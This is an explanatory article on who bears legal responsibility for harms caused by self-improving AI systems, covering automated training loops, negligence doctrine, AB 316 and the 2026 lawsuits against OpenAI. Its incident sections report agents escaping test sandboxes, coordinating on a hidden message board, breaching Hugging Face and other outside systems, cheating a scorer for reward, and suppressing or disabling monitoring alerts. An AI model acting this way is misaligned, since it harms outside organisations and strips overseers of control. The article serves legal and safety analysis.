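# Legal responsibility for harms caused by self-improving AI systems: liability, fines and shutdown powers

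## What is a self-improving AI system, and what can the law do about one?

A self-improving AI system does part of the work of making itself, or the model that will replace it, more capable. Laboratories, the companies that train frontier models, now hand much of this work to models they have already built. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and several laws set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Legal responsibility for a self-improving system means the rules on who pays for the harm it causes, who faces punishment and who may stop it. Those rules began to matter in practice in 2026, when AI agents in training or testing broke into the computers of outside organisations. An agent is a model that uses software tools and acts over many steps towards a goal. An agent owns nothing, and no court can fine or imprison it, so responsibility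 has to fall on a person or company. Which one depends a good deal on how laboratories divide the work between machines and people.

### How an automated training loop works

An automated training loop is a process in which AI systems carry out steps of training or improving an AI model, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a laboratory may want a model to get better at repairing software. A model writes the code for the experiment and generates practice tasks, perhaps ten thousand broken programs, each with a check that passes only once the program works. The model being trained attempts every task many times. A grader, which may be the check itself or another model that reads the attempt, scores each attempt, and the training code adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method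 is called reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, an agent monitors the run, restarts it after a crash, compares the results with earlier ones and launches the next run with altered settings. If the new model is better, it takes over writing the code, generating the tasks and grading the attempts in the next round.

Parts of this cycle are ordinary practice. The builders of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training, had a language model rate pages for educational value and trained a filter on the ratings. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) survey many such methods and reserve the term self-improvement for processes that run without people labelling or correcting the data along the way, and in which each round builds on the output of the last. Their definition includes methods that improve a model's answers while it is running but don't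 change its parameters, which a statute covering only "training" would miss.

Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an experiment that comes fairly close to this on a small scale. The company gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and let them propose hypotheses, test them and share findings. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

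### Four degrees of automation

The automation of AI research ranges from a chatbot that drafts a few lines of code to a loop that runs without people. The most useful scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI broke the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works alone). For legal purposes, the ratings above zero reduce to four degrees of automation.

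| Degree | Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | 1–2 | Looks things up, drafts code, speeds up parts of a task | Drive the work and review it |
| AI on assigned research tasks | 3 | Does large pieces of a task under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AI leading under supervision | 4 | Completes most of a task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course, approve the output |
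| A loop without people | 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Each task is rated separately, so one company can work at all four degrees at once. The degree affects where a court would look for a mistake. Where AI serves as a tool, a person made or checked each decision, and the court can examine whether that person took care. Where AI leads, the supervisor may have approved a result without seeing the steps that produced it, and any fault lies in the supervision. In a loop without people, the only human decisions left to examine are starting the loop and not stopping it.

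### How far the laboratories have gone

Anthropic publishes an index built on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, but Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. These figures are Anthropic's own estimates, compiled from internal records that include Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that no standard method exists and that letting AI judge AI-made work carries risks.

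It is hard to tell from outside how much oversight the word "supervises" describes. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second monitor reads the records afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people, as Mint also reported. Employees also see the results of the agents they direct, but nobody looks at most of the steps, so a good part of this work already fits the definition of an automated training loop. However, Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported a finding from Anthropic that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

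OpenAI's claim is more modest. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This fits the degree in which AI performs assigned research tasks, though some of the work borders on the next degree.

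None of these figures shows that models are improving faster. For most of 2026 a sceptic could argue that they were not, or not by much. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that more AI-written code made the technology helpful but not a "great leap". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the released models alone are also consistent with capability having jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise having improved at its old rate.

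That argument has been weaker since 5 November 2026, when the nonprofit evaluator METR published the results of 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the change to AI, but called that number uncertain.

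There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the doubling. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning in full either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative.

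AI research can also speed up without becoming a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop requires each improvement in the models to bring about the next without losing force, even as the easy ideas run out and computing stays scarce. In July 2026, two METR researchers, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed a paper on whether the feedback is strong enough for this. Slower steps in the process can limit it. Anthropic found that once Claude produced more code, human review of the code became the bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt the acceleration within a year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR also judged AI not yet able to make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Laboratories have thus reached the degree of self-improvement at which AI leads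 under supervision, for about a quarter of the work at one of them, while a loop that runs without people is still a forecast.

### Who might answer, and by what means

The company is the obvious candidate for legal responsibility because it owns the model, profits from it and has more money than anyone else involved. Its executives decide how much to spend on safeguards and whether to continue after a warning. A researcher working under them starts the run, and one researcher can now start a large amount of AI work. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users each consume more than $7,000 of model output a day.

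Outside testers and suppliers of computing power also matter. Testers may learn of a danger before the public does, and a tester who builds a leaky test environment can contribute to the harm. Their access is growing. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. Suppliers of computing power, who rent out the chips, could cut off a run, but they generally see how much computing a customer uses, not what the customer's model is learning.

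Suppose an agent in a training run breaks into a hospital's records system and the hospital spends $2 million on repairs. The law has four tools for such a case, which differ in who uses them and when.

Damages are money that a court orders whoever caused the harm to pay the victim, here $2 million from the laboratory to the hospital. The victim has to sue and prove that the defendant caused the loss. Under negligence, the hospital must also prove that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, which strict liability does not require. A laboratory that expects to pay damages for break-ins has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

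A civil penalty is a fine that a regulator or attorney general can seek when someone breaks a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. If the rule required a monitor on every training run, the laboratory would owe the fine for running without one, even if the agent had never left its test environment. The money normally goes to the state, so the hospital would still have to sue to recover the cost of its repairs. Some 2026 proposals would impose civil penalties for exceeding a limit on the pace of self-improvement.

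Criminal penalties add prison and the stigma of a conviction. A prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what the accused knew or intended. Prosecution therefore suits a researcher who knowingly switched off the monitor, but is a poor fit for the hospital's case if nobody foresaw what the agent would do. This will happen more often as AI leads more of the work. Courts can also convict companies, but can only fine or restrict them.

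A shutdown order is a binding government order to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system or a training run. It is the only one of the four tools that can stop the agent before it reaches the hospital, if the authority knows about the run in time. Its effect also depends on how much it covers. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, computing for models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but extra work on other models used about 85% of the computing this freed, by OpenAI's own count. An order against one model may mostly shift training to the same company's other models.

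### Shavell's four tests

Economists of law have long compared rules that make injurers pay afterwards with rules that constrain them beforehand. In the standard treatment, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School named four considerations for choosing between the two (Shavell 1984).

One factor is who knows more about the risk. If the party running it knows more than the authorities do, liability has the advantage, because it lets that party choose the precautions. Laboratories know more about their own training runs than any government does, and the amount that Anthropic redacted from METR's report gives an idea of how much more. But a company cannot weigh a risk it does not understand, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

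The next two tests concern two things that weaken the threat of damages. An injurer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court would award, or it may never be sued. Let p be the chance of an accident, H the harm, A the injurer's assets and q the chance that a victim sues and wins. The accident costs society p × H on average, but the injurer expects to pay only p × q × (the smaller of H and A). With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion harm, the social cost is $1 billion. A laboratory with $50 billion in assets and an even chance of escaping suit expects to pay $25 million, and has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. The laboratory could pay the hospital's $2 million in full, so in that case only the chance of escaping suit weakens the incentive. That chance could be large, because a victim may never learn which laboratory's agent was responsible, especially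 when the model was in internal use (running inside the laboratory without a public release).

The remaining test for choosing between liability and regulation is administrative cost. Shavell lists the costs of liability as legal services, the litigants' time and the running of the courts. These arise mostly when harm has occurred, whereas a regulator also has to inspect runs that cause no harm. This favours liability if accidents are rare and small.

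The tests favour liability for some harms and regulation for others. A break-in at a hospital resembles the ordinary accidents that Shavell would leave mainly to liability, so long as the victim can trace it. A catastrophe that no company could pay for belongs with the large hazards to health and the environment that he would regulate directly. Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and the threat of a lawsuit is weakened. By this reasoning, a legislature could require minimum safeguards for every automated training loop and still make the laboratory pay for harm that those safeguards fail to prevent.

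## What has gone wrong so far, and who has answered for it?

Something close to the invented hospital example happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Four months later, several states and nonprofits had sued OpenAI or opened investigations. No court had ruled, and Hugging Face was not among the plaintiffs.

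### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service on 8 July, and they soon reached the internet. On 9 July, one of them took control of an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

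Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to examine its own agents. It linked them to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

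California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a different account of the discovery in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. By either account, OpenAI found out about a week after the intrusion ended. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could not have named a defendant.

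The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets with apparent links to cybersecurity tests, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports. A claim for damages would therefore probably rest on the cost of investigating and repairing the systems. OpenAI was also a victim, since its agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters and could read 956 stored secrets.

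### What OpenAI knew, and what it had switched off

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, and Axios reports that the on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading that response did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

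OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have. The blog post's wording would be much more useful to a plaintiff who has to prove negligence, because it suggests that OpenAI ought to have acted sooner.

OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse. For these evaluations, OpenAI had also left off the instructions and software it wraps around its public ChatGPT models, to measure what the models could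 do without them. It found that these safeguards can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

Training was part of the cause. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, given the task of recreating a piece of software, broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had thus learned to look for ways around obstacles before OpenAI gave them tasks that were perhaps impossible to solve honestly.

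OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at the company and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. Judging by their recorded reasoning, the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept the cheated answers. This was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

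The investigators took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the matters a court would most want to know about: the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. Most of what the public knows about these matters comes from OpenAI, which, as Forlini points out, has not released the exact prompt it gave the agents.

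### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had breached the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems in pre-release tests, though the extent of the damage is unclear from the press coverage.

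Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, according to the California Attorney General. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, the models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If that is right, the agents accessed a foreign government's data before they turned to Hugging Face.

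On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. On 26 August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause any activity that triggered its most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The September alert may have had a lower rating. If it did not, OpenAI broke its own rule within a month of announcing it, but there is no penalty for a company that breaks a rule it set for itself.

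In early October OpenAI also reported that agents already working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions this among the facts Bonta relies on.

The table sorts the incidents by the stage at which they arose.

| Incident | Laboratory | Stage | Outsiders affected |
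|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, from May | OpenAI | Training | None named |
| Data on Australian government websites, June | OpenAI | Testing or development (California does not separate them) | Australian government |
| Hugging Face and Modal customer, July | OpenAI | Testing | Hugging Face, one Modal customer |
| Breaches disclosed in July | Anthropic | Testing | Three organisations, and 15 systems that ran the package |
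| Breaches disclosed after the Hugging Face attack | Meta | Testing | Not named |
| Contact with an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI | Training | Operator of the chatbot |
| Suppressed monitoring alerts, reported in October | OpenAI | Neither: agents in everyday internal use | None reported |

Few of these are harms from self-improvement in the strict sense. In the tests, the agents were trying to pass an examination, and nothing they took from Hugging Face was used to build a better model. The training incidents are closer, because a reinforcement learning run can count as an automated training loop, but no laboratory has reported that an AI system was designing its successor when the trouble began. A statute limited to recursive self-improvement would have applied to none of the seven entries in the table. A statute covering automated training loops would have applied to the run of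 20 September but not to the break-in, which training had helped to cause.

The table is also incomplete. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, most of the information an outsider would need to judge the company's record was still private in November.

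### What the incidents share in law

The models that did most of the damage at Hugging Face were not on sale at the time. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the research model for nearly all the rest. Rules that take effect when a company sells or releases a model would have applied too late. This is especially awkward for product liability, which concerns defective products that someone has made or sold.

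The victims also had no agreement with the laboratory covering the risk. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not bought the research model or accepted any terms for its use. The Australian government and the owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package had no connection to the tests. A laboratory can use a contract to limit what it owes its customers, but not what it owes strangers, and these strangers had no chance to ask for safeguards beforehand.

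Outsiders who helped set up the test can also share responsibility. Cybersecurity experts outside OpenAI built ExploitGym and had speculated that some of its tasks might be impossible. Another company made the software through which the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could argue that both contributed to the accident. The argument looks weak here, since OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure and chose which safeguards to leave off. It would be stronger if a laboratory had hired an outside firm to run the test and the firm had left a connection open by mistake.

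### The laboratory's own pauses

OpenAI acted before any court or regulator required it to. It locked away the research model's weights (the files that hold its parameters), delayed large training runs and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also began to require monitoring of the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above in all training and testing that involves tool use. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said it had moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026).

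After Florida asked a court in September to restrict OpenAI's work, a spokesman said the company had paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. OpenAI said these pauses were costly, and they suggest that the company did not need a fine to take the matter seriously. But OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it ended. The major laboratories have since signed a nonbinding White House agreement on responsible development (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

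### Investigations and lawsuits

State attorneys general were the first to act. On 4 August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October. At about the same time, the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). METR testified in Congress that many frontier laboratories rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’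 summer hacking spree*, 2026).

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first lawsuit over the break-in on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it did not know. The company calls the suit completely without merit.

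California filed its own suit on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on Hugging Face coming forward. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Altman called the Hugging Face incident a complete mistake but rejected Bonta's description of the company's conduct.

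California wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of profits from unlawful practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. Sixty of OpenAI's heaviest internal users consume more than $400,000 worth of model output in a single day. If the court instead counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $3.5 million. The court order and the loss of profits are therefore a much larger threat to the company than the penalties. KPBS reports that the state also wants damages, but the title of the complaint does not list them.

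Other plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict self-improvement itself. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want the company barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). There is no agreed test for such alignment, so the order might amount to a ban in practice. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Florida has made a narrower request, for outside oversight of any new model OpenAI develops. Its motion was still pending in November, according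 to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Nearly all of this pressure falls on companies. But Florida's motion is part of a June lawsuit over ChatGPT in which the state's Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable. California has named only the two OpenAI entities but left room to add up to 100 more defendants. News reports on the lawsuits up to late November 2026 mention no settlement, fine or criminal charge over any of the break-ins. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which would make it harder to prosecute the company for deliberate hacking.

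## Does existing law already make the laboratory pay?

Most of the lawsuits of 2026 came from states and nonprofits that want to change how laboratories work. A victim that only wants compensation has to rely mostly on law much older than AI agents. In the earlier example, a hospital spends $2 million on repairs after an agent escapes a training run and breaks into its records system. Its best claim in the United States is negligence. It has a fair chance of winning if it can trace the agent, find out which precautions the laboratory skipped and show that the law compensates its kind of loss. Computer-crime law and product liability are a poor fit for a model still in training, even though they sound closer to what happened.

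### Duty and breach

To win a negligence claim, the hospital must prove that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that is recoverable in negligence.

Duty is probably the easiest of these. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty doesn't come from a contract, so it doesn't matter that the hospital never dealt with the laboratory, or that the laboratory never released the model. In one of the paper's examples, written two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, researchers ask a model they are assessing to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. Van der Merwe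 and colleagues thought it plausible that existing law would already make the company liable.

Breach is harder, because the hospital has to show what a reasonable laboratory would have done. The best-known way of making this precise is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Let B be the burden of a precaution, p the probability of the accident that the precaution would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving the precaution out is careless if

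B < p × L

Suppose a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning costs $50,000 for one training run. Without it there is a 5% chance that an agent breaks into an outside system and does $2 million of damage, and with it the chance is 1%. (All these numbers are invented.) The monitor therefore prevents $80,000 of expected loss (p × L = 0.04 × $2 million), so a careful laboratory would have spent the $50,000. If the monitor cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would prevent $20,000 of expected loss, and leaving it out would not be careless.

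L includes the loss to everyone the escape could foreseeably hurt, not just to the hospital that sues. If an escaped agent would typically do $2 million of damage at each of three organisations, even the less effective monitor would prevent $60,000 of expected loss, and the laboratory should have used it.

B, the burden of a precaution, can also be much larger than the price of the software, because some precautions interfere with the work they are meant to protect. The safeguards that OpenAI left off during the July tests would have prevented it from measuring the models' unrestrained abilities, and B includes that loss. A monitor that only watches would interfere far less, so a plaintiff would do better to complain about a missing monitor than about missing safeguards.

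Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and judges usually tell American juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. The probability of harm is the hardest number to estimate. But laboratories now keep records of their own incidents, and OpenAI has recorded more than 80. A company with such a record will struggle to argue that the probability was negligible.

### Safety standards and published promises

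Instead of using numbers, courts often look at common practice in the industry, but they don't treat it as decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case, also decided by Hand's court, about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without one, and found a breach of the duty of care. A laboratory therefore can't defend itself simply by showing that its competitors run tests in the same way.

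Kierans and colleagues conclude from this that voluntary standards already have some legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. A plaintiff can cite the framework as a description of reasonable practice even if no law requires the laboratory to follow it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and breaking a safety statute as even stronger evidence. But a company that complied with every regulation can usually still lose in court, unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

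A laboratory's published policies can also be evidence, because they show which precautions the company considered feasible and worth taking. For example, OpenAI has a rule about pausing after its most severe alerts. If a run continued for two hours after such an alert and an agent reached the hospital in the second hour, the hospital's lawyers could show the rule to a jury. The jury might still decide that the company had promised more than reasonable care requires.

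American rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. The rules OpenAI adopted in August would therefore do little to prove negligence in July, but they could count against the company in a case about an escape in September.

This gives laboratories a reason to promise less. English lawyers have discussed a similar problem with software updates, since a developer that issues updates to address risks may be more likely to owe its users a duty of care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* argues that this is unlikely to discourage updates, because withholding one makes an injury more likely and could itself be a breach. The argument is weaker for published policies, because a laboratory can take a precaution without announcing it.

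### Causation and California's AB 316

The hospital must next show that the precaution would have prevented the break-in. The lack of a monitor is irrelevant if a monitor would have raised the alarm too late. It may also be irrelevant if staff would have ignored the alarm. But ignoring it could be careless too, and under vicarious liability an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness.

Courts also sometimes excuse a careless defendant when an independent and unforeseeable act intervenes between the carelessness and the harm. A laboratory might claim that the agent's own decision was such an act. Legislators in California worried about this defense, and a California Legislature analysis gives an example in which an AI system misdiagnoses a patient and the defendant denies liability because the system acted independently.

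Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The statute defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with some level of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs. It does not require the system to have been sold or released, so it covers an agent in a training run as well as a commercial chatbot.

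AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The hospital still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and the laboratory may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The laboratory can't defend itself by saying that the agent did it, but it can argue that no reasonable laboratory would have expected the agent to do it. Both arguments rely on much the same facts, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. The foreseeability argument also becomes weaker with each incident that becomes public. After July 2026, a laboratory could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable for an agent in a hacking test to attack a real company, but it might still make that claim about an agent that did so while learning to schedule deliveries.

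Plaintiffs may not always need to prove what went wrong inside a model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from the circumstances, without examining the car's data. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that enters a hospital's records system, where it plainly should not be.

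The inference is less secure for the agent than for a driver who runs a red light, because nobody knows how often agents escape from a careful laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported break-ins in 2026. Either careful laboratories have escapes too, or all three companies were careless. A court can find a whole industry careless, as the tugboat case shows, but it would probably want expert evidence first.

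### Which losses count

A careless laboratory does not have to pay for all the harm that results. The general duty of care protects people and property, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the duties concerning other kinds of injury are more limited. Personal injury is the clearest case, as when a patient receives the wrong drug because an agent altered her records.

The hospital is less certain to recover its $2 million. If the agent destroyed files or disabled machines, the hospital can argue that it suffered property damage. If the agent only looked around and copied files, the hospital lost only days of work and the money it spent on investigators and new passwords. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for it in negligence cases. Hugging Face could have the same problem, because most of the harm it has reported is intrusion and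 copying.

A California jury could also reduce the damages in proportion to the hospital's own share of the fault, for example if the hospital had ignored a known hole in its software for a year.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does something human hackers go to prison for. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent allow some victims to sue, as well as allowing prosecution. Both laws cover the cost of investigating an intrusion, a kind of loss that negligence law handles poorly.

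Both laws are hard to apply because they depend on what somebody knew or intended. An agent is not a legal person, so a court deciding whether someone acted "knowingly", as California's law requires, has to ask what a human knew. The people who started the training run knew they were training a model but had probably never heard of the hospital. Even in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI deliberately had its agents hack, the intended targets were inside the test.

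English law on deceit also requires a human state of mind, and it suggests how much human involvement a court might look for. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a false statement by a chatbot can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood or was reckless about the truth, and intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that no one needs to have reviewed the particular statement, but people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the system's objectives or deploying it.

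If American courts treated break-ins the same way, a laboratory that learned its agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue could be liable. One that overlooked the warnings would probably not be, however careless it was. AB 316 removes a defence, but the nonprofit suing OpenAI under the Californian law would still have to prove knowledge.

### Will courts impose strict liability on their own?

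Under strict liability, the hospital could avoid the dispute about monitors and reasonable care. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, they consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier models could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large, but courts are quite hesitant to add new activities to this category.

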